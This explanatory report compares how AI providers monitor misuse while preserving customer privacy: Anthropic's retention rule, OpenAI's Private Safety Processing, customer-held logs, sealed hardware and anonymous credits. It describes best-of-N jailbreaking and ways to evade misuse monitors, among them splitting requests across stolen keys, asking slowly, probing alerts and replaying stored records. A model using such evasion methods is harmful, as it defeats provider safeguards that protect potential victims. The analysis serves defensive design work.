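On 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days on its "covered models", those whose abilities it thinks would make misuse especially dangerous. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up to use these models. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

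A company that used Anthropic's API could limit retention to one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep ZDR in the rest. Companies that reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud also had to turn on retention, but the text stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

By late November, the list on Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* had grown to six models: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Earlier Claude models remain available with zero data retention, so a customer that insists on it falls further behind the newest models with each release.

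Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time. Anthropic's other examples were state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the weakest of these reasons for keeping text. It produces hundreds of blocked requests from one account, which a provider can count without storing. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results even under zero data retention (ZDR). Espionage is a better reason, because the investigators of the 2025 campaign needed the text to see what the separate jobs added up to.

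By default, no Anthropic staff can read the kept conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, but cannot alter the log that records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and see a record of who opened their data.

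These rules protect customers against curious employees, but do less against a court order, because the text still exists and Anthropic holds it.

### What customers objected to

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarises its talks with more than 100 organisations, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Customers generally understood why Anthropic wanted the logs, but many, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

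One objection was that a company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data has to tell all of its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Anthropic's customers also did not want its staff to review flagged text, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. The customers' own employees already had the training and clearance. They also needed any automated monitoring to meet their regulators' standards.

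The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that EU data protection law makes it awkward for European companies to approve storage by a provider.

Anthropic published its summary together with its solution, so the summary emphasises the objections that the solution answers. It does not mention any customer that objected to the monitoring itself.

### OpenAI's answer: Private Safety Processing

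On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) and promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. The same post said that some recent releases had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said that it needed some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

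Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, fills in much of the detail that OpenAI left out of the preview. The system works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, the model answers, and OpenAI's classifiers check the exchange as they do for other customers.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the reply.
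3. It writes the encrypted record to the customer's own Amazon or Azure storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy.
4. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related records together and look for patterns of misuse.
5. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal consisting of a category and a severity.
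6. OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal. The customer can investigate with its own records.

The customer must not delete the records before they expire. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open the records, so the customer's key service presumably has to take part each time the monitor reads one. The customer could then see how often the monitor reads them.

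With PSP, the provider retains nothing, but Convective points out that the customer now holds up to 30 days of AI conversations and has to protect them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

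A customer without suitable storage can end up with a different retention arrangement. OpenAI has two replacements for customers whose ZDR it withdraws on a particular model. Under "private retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own systems, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. Under "safety retention", staff may read text that the classifiers flag. In the August preview, OpenAI said customers would control the keys to any text it stored for PSP. Its current API documentation describes the private-retention logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the keys.

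### Anthropic's answer: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed course on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Its automated systems still check a rolling window of each customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. But the customer can keep the stored text in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read anything.

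Large banks shaped the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a banking security group worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could keep the text in its own storage and still let Anthropic's staff review flags. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Storage should be cheap for most companies, since a million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each add up to 600 gigabytes over 30 days.

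The table compares the June rule with the two customer-held designs. The EFS column assumes a customer that has turned on all three options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer uses their clouds | The customer's Amazon or Azure storage | The customer's cloud account |
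| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it turns on its own keys; OpenAI's key alone is then not enough | The customer |
| What runs the analysis | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; Anthropic doesn't say what it receives |
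| Who may read the text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
| Who can act | Anthropic | OpenAI can restrict the account; the customer can deal with the user | The customer; Anthropic doesn't describe its own role |

### What exists in December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed PSP as a form of ZDR and cited the technical white paper that the company had promised in August.

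Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in the autumn, but on 24 November it was still describing the rollout as upcoming. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same terms to their business customers. Anthropic calls the arrangement temporary and can change or withdraw it, for example if it finds misuse.

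For nearly three months, Anthropic has let these customers use its strongest models without storing the logs it called necessary in June. Its classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic may have concluded that vetted companies pose little risk, or that it would otherwise lose them to OpenAI. It has not said in its announcement or on its help pages how many cases of misuse it had found using the 30-day logs, so outsiders can't judge how much the exemption reduces safety.

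Neither company's announcement gives recall or false positive rates for these systems, and neither company mentions an independent audit in its announcement or current documentation. A white paper is a company's description of its own design, so someone outside the company would have to check the running system to confirm that staff can't reach the text. Gogia thought the architecture was perfectly feasible but that verification was the hard part. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving safety checks, called them "an open area of exploration" in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

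Even if the records are stored elsewhere, the prompt still reaches the provider's servers in readable form when the model answers, and the monitor has to decrypt old records to analyse them. Trusted execution environments are one way to reduce this exposure.

### How much a partial record can catch

Under its June rule, Anthropic keeps every exchange, while PSP stores only those that a classifier refers or that are sampled. Suppose someone splits a harmful plan into twelve innocent-looking questions. If the classifier refers none of them and OpenAI samples 1% of traffic at random, the chance that at least two are stored is about 0.6%. If the classifier has a 20% chance of referring each question, the chance rises to about 73%.

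The exchanges PSP can connect therefore depend mostly on how readily the classifier refers them. OpenAI's announcement includes neither the referral threshold nor the sampling rate. OpenAI can set a low threshold because the extra records go into the customer's storage and no OpenAI employee reads them.

Slow attackers are hard to catch under all these designs. A 30-day record never holds more than five questions from someone who asks one a week. If each question triples the odds of misuse, as in the earlier example, five questions raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 400. Providers could keep safety signals for longer than text, but that helps only if the early questions trigger one.

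### The employee

Customer-held logs work best in cases such as a bank clerk using the bank's AI account to write malware. The bank knows the clerk's name, job and normal work, and it can suspend the clerk the same day. The provider may see only requests from the bank's software under one shared key, in which case it couldn't tell the clerk from thousands of colleagues. Banks have long monitored their staff for this kind of threat, and Anthropic reports that customers wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

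The bank must also deal with the false alarms. If its staff hold 100,000 conversations a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, its reviewers must check 100 innocent conversations a day. A monitor that flags patterns instead of single conversations should produce fewer false alarms. A small firm would get far fewer flags but may have nobody qualified to judge them, and the alerts won't help if the person who reads them is the one misusing the service.

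Employees may also see the arrangement as a loss of privacy. A clerk who asks a chatbot about depression or a pay dispute probably has more to fear from a manager with access to the logs than from a reviewer at an AI company. Neither company's announcement covers limits on how employers may use the records, so employees have to rely on their employer's policy and local labour law.

### The thief with a stolen key

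A customer whose key has been stolen is a victim and wants to know about it. Anthropic gave stolen credentials as a reason for monitoring, since theft is hard to spot without comparing traffic with the customer's usual behaviour. If an accountancy firm receives a flag about attacks on power stations, it will know at once that it did not make the request and will cancel the key. The provider would be less sure and would have to ask the firm.

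This works if the firm responds to its alerts. A flag that arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday while the thief keeps using the key. With PSP, OpenAI also receives a signal and could suspend the key. Anthropic does not say whether it would suspend a key under EFS if the customer failed to respond.

Thieves often have several keys. A thief who spreads the twelve questions over four companies' keys leaves three in each company's logs, and three questions raise the odds only to about 1 in 3,700. Someone would have to analyse the logs together to connect the questions. Both companies say that their systems are meant to find patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether that includes the accounts of different customers. If so, the monitor mixes each customer's text, at least briefly, with its competitors' text. Otherwise, a campaign that rotates stolen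 keys could stay hidden from all its victims.

If the thief uses Claude to sort through files stolen from a hospital, customer-held logs could also put some of those files in the accountancy firm's storage, leaving the firm with patients' records it did not ask for.

### The customer that is the abuser

If the customer itself is a front for a spy agency or a fraud, the suspect holds the logs, the keys and the full alerts. An alert would warn it that the monitor had noticed something, and it could then test new wording against the monitor until the alerts stopped.

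OpenAI can still take some action in this case because the safety signals it receives include the category and severity. It already acts on automatic scores alone in its checks on GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for another seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. A similar procedure would work with safety signals.

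But OpenAI would know much less than Anthropic did in 2025, when Anthropic's staff could identify and warn the victims. A signal labelled "cyberattack, severe" doesn't identify the victims, so OpenAI could close the account but would have little to tell the organisations under attack or the police.

OpenAI can also move a suspicious customer to safety retention and read what its classifiers flag from then on. It must give the customer written notice first, so a spy would have time to leave, and records from before the notice would stay in the spy's own storage.

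Providers therefore guard against dishonest customers mainly by choosing who gets these terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict them to approved organisations, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a spy agency. Most of the abuse in Anthropic's threat reports came through false accounts, resellers and stolen keys. The weak point, as in the chikungunya case, is an approved company that sells access to others. Anthropic's temporary ZDR terms let some products extend the exemption to such companies' customers, so Anthropic would need to check those customers about as carefully as its own.

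### Can a customer hide or change the logs?

A customer that controls the storage can delete records, replace them or cut off the monitor's access by revoking a key. OpenAI's index makes deletion fairly easy to notice, because an entry would point to a missing record. OpenAI could also detect changes if it kept a hash of each encrypted record in the index and the monitor checked each record it fetched against that hash. Convective mentions the index but not a hash, though many forms of encryption detect changes by themselves.

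A missing record proves very little, because a storage fault, a badly configured deletion rule and a cover-up all leave the same gap. The provider therefore needs a rule for what to do when records are missing. It could refuse further requests until the storage works again. OpenAI requires customers to set up the storage before they can use ZDR with PSP, but does not say in its announcement or API documentation what happens if the storage fails later. Anthropic doesn't say either, although EFS gives customers control of the keys, the access rules and the audit logs.

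Customers also decide what to do with the alerts. A bank could close every flag as a false positive, and Anthropic has described no way to detect this. Anthropic could receive counts of flags by category and by how the customer resolved them, which would reveal almost nothing about the text. It could then question a customer that had received 50 serious flags and confirmed none.

### Appealing a false alarm

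If a provider holds the text, a wrongly flagged customer can ask the provider to review it again. Under PSP, OpenAI has only the category and severity, so the customer has to supply the evidence. The customer can investigate with its own records and choose what to share with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation.

This gives the customer more control but also puts it under pressure. A drug company whose account OpenAI has restricted may have to reveal unpublished research to regain access, and a law firm may have no right to reveal its client's documents. The customer could send a summary, but OpenAI could not easily tell whether it was misleading. A better arrangement, which neither company has announced, might let an outside expert with the right clearance read the records and report only a verdict.

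Under EFS, the customer's reviewers can dismiss a false flag themselves, which is simpler for everyone as long as Anthropic takes no action of its own. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement how to appeal such an action. A wrongly flagged employee would have to persuade the employer, because Anthropic doesn't have the conversation.

Anthropic hasn't said in the announcement whether EFS still lets it keep text that the classifiers flag as a request arrives, as ZDR does. If it does, a false alarm could leave a customer's text with Anthropic even after the customer has moved its logs into its own storage.

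### Whether a court could reach the logs

Anthropic's 30-day logs could be subject to an order like the one that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats in 2025, and Anthropic's rule allows longer retention when the law requires it.

Customer-held logs are harder for a provider's opponents in a lawsuit to reach. A newspaper suing OpenAI would have to demand records from hundreds of companies that aren't part of the case. It might still argue that OpenAI controls the records, since American rules on evidence cover documents that a party controls even if someone else stores them. That argument is weaker if OpenAI's staff can't open the records without the customer's key. OpenAI would still hold the index and the safety signals, and a court could demand those.

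However, customer-held logs also help the customer's legal opponents. Someone suing a bank could request the prompts its employees wrote in the relevant month. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so it may have to suspend the 30-day deletion. Under real zero data retention (ZDR), the provider would have had no prompts to hand over, though the company may have copies in its own software. Companies that adopt customer-held logs should therefore expect the records to be used in employment disputes and regulatory investigations as well as in security work.

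### Consumers and flagged images

Individuals can't choose Anthropic's new options, which are for organisations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that ZDR doesn't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans either. Individuals would gain little from customer-held logs as they stand, since few have a cloud account or anyone to review their alerts. A criminal with a personal account would also receive the alerts about their own misuse. A design for consumers would need someone else to hold the records or the keys.

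Even for business customers, PSP leaves in place OpenAI's exception for images flagged as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI still keeps for a person to review. The classifier will sometimes be wrong, so a hospital that uploads photographs of a child's rash could have one kept and viewed by a stranger, whatever retention terms it has negotiated.

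## Running the monitor inside sealed hardware

Even when customers hold their own logs, the provider's servers handle readable text while the model answers and the monitor checks old records. In a trusted execution environment, the processor does this work in memory that the provider's staff can't read. But a sealed program could still copy every prompt to a file, so the customer also needs to know which program is running.

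### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for iPhone requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why an ordinary promise not to keep data is hard to check. A new software version might log more than the last, or a machine that decrypts incoming traffic might record thousands of requests while staff look for a fault.

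Apple relies on remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of what software it is running and someone elsewhere checks the signature. The statement contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software, so any change to the program changes the measurement. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without outsiders noticing.
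2. The phone asks for available servers and receives a short list, with a certificate and a signed measurement for each.
3. The phone looks for each measurement in the log. It sends nothing to a server whose measurement is missing.
4. The phone encrypts the request with the public keys of the approved servers. The machines that route the traffic can't open it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes both.

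Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server remotely. The servers also have no general-purpose logging and can send out only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance. Each restart creates new random keys for the disk, which makes any data left on it unreadable.

The system also hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without identifying the sender. An attacker who has taken over one server therefore can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. But a misuse monitor on Apple's servers also can't link requests to an account to build up a history.

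### Who vouches for the hardware

*PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple in effect owns the keys that sign it. If Apple were dishonest, it could certify a server that broke its own rules.

Apple has since dealt with part of this objection. In 2026 it began running some requests on Google's cloud, using NVIDIA's graphics processors and Intel's sealed virtual machines. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component that could leak user data there depends on at least two independent vendors, but Apple still decides which software its phones will trust.

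Other companies have built similar systems, but outsiders can check some of them much better than others:

- Apple publishes the software images that its servers run. SecurityWeek reported that it also released the source code of some components, including the program that filters logs.
- Google announced Private AI Compute in 2025. It runs on Google's own AI chips and AMD processors. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source alternative, criticises Google for publishing neither the source code nor the finished programs.
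- Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp messages that users send to its AI. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's promise that nobody can read them, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".
- TikTok published the code of its Private Verifiable Compute in December 2025, according to a talk by Sun and Guzzo (2026), *Private AI*.
- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells sealed processing to businesses. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that it plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data.

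Anthropic has published a research paper on the subject but no working system. Anthropic lists three properties the hardware needs: not even the operating system can read the sealed memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and the hardware can sign a proof of the code it is running.

### What the seal costs in speed

OpenPcc uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, which any cloud company can buy. The chip makers vouch for the hardware, so the company that runs the service doesn't certify itself.

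Its designers had to deal with an attacker who passes on a genuine attestation but replaces the server's public key with the attacker's own. To prevent this, the server gives its public key K to an outside verifier run by Intel. The verifier adds a fresh random number, the nonce, and signs a token that contains

h = SHA-512(nonce ‖ K)

where SHA-512 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings. The customer's software computes the same hash from the key it received and sends nothing if the two differ.

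A full attestation takes about two seconds, but the customer's software repeats it only when the token expires. With N requests per token, the average cost of attestation is

2,032 / N + 1.53 milliseconds per request

This comes to 21.9 milliseconds at 100 requests and 3.6 at 1,000. The researchers also compared the whole system with an unprotected version on the same machine, using Llama-3 8B, a small open model. The typical wait for the first word rose by 6.73%, and the model then wrote 3.78% more slowly. In the worst case, a single very short prompt, the wait rose by 28.9%.

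These overheads are small for a bank or a hospital, but the test used one graphics processor and the largest models need many. OpenPcc does not yet have a way for one attestation to cover them all. The paper also gives its own design full marks for user anonymity and reproducible software, although the prototype still lacks both a reproducible build and the relay that would hide network addresses.

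### A classifier behind the seal

A provider could add a misuse classifier to the sealed program. The classifier would read the prompt and reply inside the sealed hardware, as the model does, and the program would send out a safety signal only when the classifier's score passed a threshold. Apple's rule for logs shows how to enforce this, because the safety signal could be another log entry whose format the company fixes in advance.

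The user couldn't switch off this check because it runs on the provider's machine. Contact-tracing apps ran on phones, as Apple's planned photo matching would have, and a determined user can modify software on a phone. The public log also prevents the provider from secretly giving one customer a more intrusive monitor, if every customer's software accepts only measurements in the log.

With eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible signals, so each one carries five bits of information, far too little to reveal a sentence. But a dishonest program could encode a customer's text across many signals. Over 1,000 requests, five bits each add up to 625 bytes, or about 100 words. The program should therefore limit the number of signals it sends per account, and outsiders could confirm the limit by reading its code.

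Sealed hardware would not make the classifier more accurate, so false alarms would be as common as in any other screening system. A provider also needs to know which account a signal concerns to act on it, so it can't copy Apple's anonymity unchanged.

### A memory only the monitor can open

To find harm split across conversations, the monitor has to remember earlier ones. Apple's servers and OpenPcc's are built to forget. A sealed monitor could keep a record for each account, encrypted so that only the approved software can read it:

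1. A separate sealed machine holds the key to the records. It gives the key to a server only after checking the server's measurement. Apple's system on Google's cloud already keeps some keys in a separate sealed machine.
2. When a request arrives, the server fetches the account's record and decrypts it inside the sealed area.
3. The classifier judges the new exchange together with the record.
4. The server updates the record, encrypts it again and stores it, perhaps in the customer's own cloud.

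The record could contain the conversations or only a running score. In the earlier example, each of twelve harmless-looking questions tripled the odds that the account was planning serious harm, and a score of a few bytes would be enough to track those odds. The hardware could keep the score much longer than a 30-day log while exposing less, so the monitor might catch someone who asks one question a week. But if the score could only rise, the monitor would eventually flag every chemistry student, so ordinary use would have to lower it.

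If the provider stores only a score for each conversation, it can't later correct the classifier's mistakes by running an improved version, because that would require the conversation itself.

Whoever stores the monitor's records can tamper with them without being able to read them. A customer running a fraud could restore last month's copy each morning, leaving the monitor with no record of newer activity. The key-holding machine could prevent this by keeping a counter for each account and rejecting any record with an outdated number. TikTok's design gives users control of the key to their stored data, which suits private notes but would let a suspect lock the monitor out of its records.

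### What happens when something goes wrong

In the abstract of a talk, Tetali, whose team at OpenAI works on these methods, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the methods' difficulties. The abstract doesn't explain them, but each follows from how the systems work.

The trust boundary is the edge of what the hardware protects. An AI agent passes data across it whenever the agent searches the web, sends an email or calls another company's software. OpenAI warns API customers that data sent to outside services falls under those services' own retention policies. If a sealed model sends a patient's notes to an ordinary booking system, the hardware no longer protects the copy that system receives.

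Appeals are difficult because the provider can't read what the monitor flagged and has to trust that the customer's copy is complete and unaltered. A program inside sealed hardware could sign a hash of each exchange, and if the customer appealed, the provider could check their copy against the signature. A customer could still leave out an embarrassing conversation, unless the signatures were numbered so that gaps would show.

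The monitor itself can malfunction. If a classifier started flagging 3% of all traffic instead of 0.05%, staff would see the number rise but couldn't open any of the flagged requests to find out why. They could test the classifier on invented prompts or ask customers to send examples. The problem is more serious during an attack, because a category and a severity aren't enough for the provider to know which victims to warn.

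Every change to the software produces a new measurement. If only the old version can open the stored records, the monitor can no longer read its earlier records after an update, and an attacker could wait for the next one. Providers change classifiers often. For example, Anthropic added a new one to Fable 5 within weeks of its launch.

The alternative is to let each new version inherit the key, but then whoever approves new versions could approve one that exports every record. The public log would show that the new version existed, but it wouldn't stop the export. The LessWrong essay argues that a subpoena can't obtain queries from a provider that can't read them. This is convincing for a system that stores nothing. But if stored records pass from one version to the next, a court could try to order the provider to write a version that reveals them.

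### What companies run today

OpenAI has come closest to combining the parts. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which runs the company's models in sealed, attested hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI still lists it as an alpha version and has given no general release date.

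OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing alongside it. If the seal works as described, the classifiers that check each request must also run inside it, since the text is unreadable anywhere else. But neither OpenAI's August announcement of Private Safety Processing nor its API documentation mentions sealed hardware. Both describe automated systems that analyse the text without staff seeing it, which a company can do on ordinary servers with access rules.

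Apple doesn't describe a misuse classifier in its accounts of Private Cloud Compute. OpenPcc has none, and its designers put jailbreaks outside the scope of their work. TikTok's talk covers only privacy goals. None of these projects has documented a deployed service that looks for misuse inside sealed hardware, and nobody has published recall or false positive rates for one.

### Attacks on the hardware

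Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed processors. Some attacks require physical access to the machine. Others use side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing or the pattern of its encrypted memory. OpenPcc leaves defense against side channels to the chip makers. Its software also accepts a processor that reports out-of-date security patches, so a customer who wanted more protection would have to tighten that rule.

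Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of a server. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the machine and turning on its tamper switch. Its main protection is to route requests without regard to who sent them, so an attacker who broke into one server would get a small, random share of the traffic.

A misuse monitor that keeps a record of each account weakens that protection, because the server has to fetch the record of the account it is serving. Anyone watching the storage can then see which server is handling which customer, so an attacker who wanted one law firm's prompts would know which machine to attack. The system could hide which record it needs by fetching many others at the same time, but this would add traffic.

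The model's working state also has to stay sealed. While it reads a prompt, a language model stores intermediate results, which services often keep to answer related requests faster. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that these results are enough to reconstruct the prompt. Its design has the server wipe them after each request, so the server has to compute them again if the user sends the same long document twice. The linear probes that Anthropic uses as classifiers read similar internal numbers, so a monitor that stored those numbers would in effect be storing the conversation.

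### Code that reports too much

Attestation proves that a server is running the published program, but users may still dislike that program. If the published classifier had a category for criticism of the government, the hardware would still certify it. Users would know more than they do with an ordinary cloud service, provided that somebody reads the code and tells them what it does.

Outsiders may also have to wait for the code. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of adding its measurement to the log, or sooner in some cases. For up to three months, phones may accept a version that no independent researcher has inspected. The delay matters less if every version eventually becomes public, because a company that cheated would probably be caught, but that would not help people whose data had already leaked.

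Inspecting a classifier is harder than inspecting ordinary code, because a classifier consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them. Publishing the numbers would also help attackers, who could try wordings on their own computers until one got past the classifier. In 2021, outsiders similarly used a copy of Apple's photo hash to make false matches.

A provider could publish everything except the classifier's weights and put only a hash of them in the log. Outsiders could then confirm that every customer gets the same classifier, that the provider hasn't changed it without a new log entry, and that only a category and a severity can leave the sealed area. They couldn't confirm what the classifier looks for, but an auditor bound to secrecy could test that, much as Apple proposed for its list of image hashes. This seems a reasonable compromise for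 malware and weapons, where the provider can publish its categories in plain language. It would be a poor one for political speech, since the public would depend entirely on the auditor.

### Computing without trusted hardware

Two cryptographic techniques avoid the need to trust a chip maker. The first, homomorphic encryption, lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The formulas behind Apple's photo matching show the principle. A server that has G³ and G⁴ but doesn't know the exponents can add them by multiplying the two values, which gives G⁷. It can double the hidden 3 by squaring G³, which gives G⁶. The server can therefore compute a weighted sum such as 2×3 + 5×4 as (G³)² · (G⁴)⁵ = G²⁶. Small exponents are easy to guess, so real schemes mix in random numbers.

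A linear probe is such a weighted sum, so computing it this way would take little time. But the model that supplies the probe's inputs must also multiply hidden numbers by each other billions of times, which is far slower. *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, a 2025 system that runs language models on graphics processors under homomorphic encryption, generates about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-token reply would take 25 minutes. OpenPcc generates 88 tokens a second for a single user and would finish the same reply in under four seconds.

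Even with faster computers, homomorphic encryption would make misuse hard to detect, because the result of the calculation is also encrypted and normally only the customer has the key. A provider could compute a misuse score for a fraudster's prompt, but only the fraudster could read it.

In multiparty computation, two or more organisations each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate together. For example, the number 7 can be split into 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and so leave a remainder of 7 after dividing by 100. One organisation gets 52 and the other gets 55. To multiply the hidden number by 3, each multiplies its own piece by 3 and keeps the remainder, giving 56 and 65. These add up to 121, which leaves 21, the correct answer, and neither organisation has seen the 7. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the organisations to exchange messages,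 and running a language model this way takes a great many of them.

SPRINT, published in 2026, reduces the computation by combining this method with differential privacy, but the provider must first retrain the model to suit it. *OpenPcc* does not report SPRINT's speed, but notes that neither technique hides metadata, such as who sent a request and when. Such metadata was enough to identify individual researchers in Anthropic's distillation cases.

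Multiparty computation would suit misuse monitoring better than homomorphic encryption because the organisations running it can agree to reveal one result and nothing else. An AI company and an independent body could each hold a piece of every prompt and jointly reveal only the category and severity of any misuse. The customer would have to trust the two never to combine their pieces, and a court with power over both could order them to do so.

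## Anonymous access that ends when a rule is broken

Anonymous credits let the provider read and screen every prompt without knowing who sent it, and a user who breaks certain rules loses money, anonymity or both. Sealed hardware instead hides the customer's text, but the provider still knows which account it came from.

In February 2026, Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin proposed such a system for AI services in *ZK API Usage Credits*. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs called smart contracts, and Crapis leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI. Today a provider can trace a prompt to an API key, the key to an account and the account to a credit card. A commenter on the proposal imagined someone asking about a local restaurant and later, in a new chat, how to overthrow the Iranian government. With an ordinary account, the provider can connect the two questions.

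### A deposit and numbered tickets

1. The user's software picks a long random secret, k. It pays a deposit into a smart contract and registers a hash of k, which the contract adds to a public list.
2. For each request, the software takes the next ticket, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. It sends the prompt with a one-time tag, computed from k and i, and a zero-knowledge proof that someone on the list has paid for this ticket.
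4. The server checks the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already seen. If the tag is new, the model answers.
5. The server sends back a signed refund, because each ticket reserves the most that a request could cost.

If D is the deposit, C the maximum cost of a request and R the refunds so far, a ticket is valid only if

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

A $100 deposit covers 500 requests at a maximum of $0.20 each. If each request actually costs $0.05, refunds raise the total to almost 2,000. The gap between the maximum and the actual cost can be much wider. A participant in the forum discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* needed a budget of over $5 to send requests that cost about a cent on average. At a $5 maximum, a $100 deposit covers only 20 requests until refunds arrive.

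### Proving a payment without pointing to it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. A simple one uses powers that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, as Apple's photo matching did. Suppose a user has published P = Gᵏ and wants to show that they know k:

1. The user picks a random number r and sends T = Gʳ.
2. The checker replies with a random number c.
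3. The user sends s = r + c·k, and the checker tests whether Gˢ = T · Pᶜ.

With k = 7, r = 4 and c = 3, the user sends s = 25, and G⁴ · (G⁷)³ = G²⁵. The checker can't work out k from 25 without knowing r. A cheat who doesn't know k could prepare a reply for one value of c, but would have to guess that value in advance.

Crapis and Buterin use a more general kind of proof that covers a whole calculation. It shows that the user's hash is on the list, that the refunds carry the server's signature, that the user has enough money, and that the software computed the tag correctly. The server learns only that one of the depositors has paid.

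### Two points on a line

A user could still try to spend one ticket twice. To prevent this, each request must include a point (x, y), where

a = Hash(k, i)
x = Hash(prompt)
y = k + a·x
tag = Hash(a)

Every ticket therefore has its own line, which crosses the vertical axis at k, and each request reveals one point on it. One point doesn't give k away. Through (2, 13) there is a line with k = 7 and slope 3, but also one with k = 1 and slope 6, and so on. If the user sends a different prompt on the same ticket, the server receives a second point with the same tag, say (5, 22). Then

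a = (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3
k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7

This is the threshold secret sharing from Apple's photo plan, with a threshold of two. Honest users never reach the threshold, because 500 requests on 500 tickets give 500 equations with 501 unknowns.

The same method can limit the rate of requests as well as spending. If the value a depends on k, the current hour and a counter that the proof keeps below 100, the 101st request in an hour has to reuse a line.

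Anyone who learns k can claim the deposit. They can also recompute the tag of every ticket the user has spent, so the server can identify all of that user's past requests and connect them to the deposit. An honest user could incur this severe penalty by accident if their software restored an old backup and reused a ticket number.

Forum participants pointed out that a dishonest user could make nine requests, deliberately spend a ticket twice and reclaim their own deposit before the provider had collected its fee. One suggested temporarily freezing such deposits so that the provider could file its claim.

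### The server as judge

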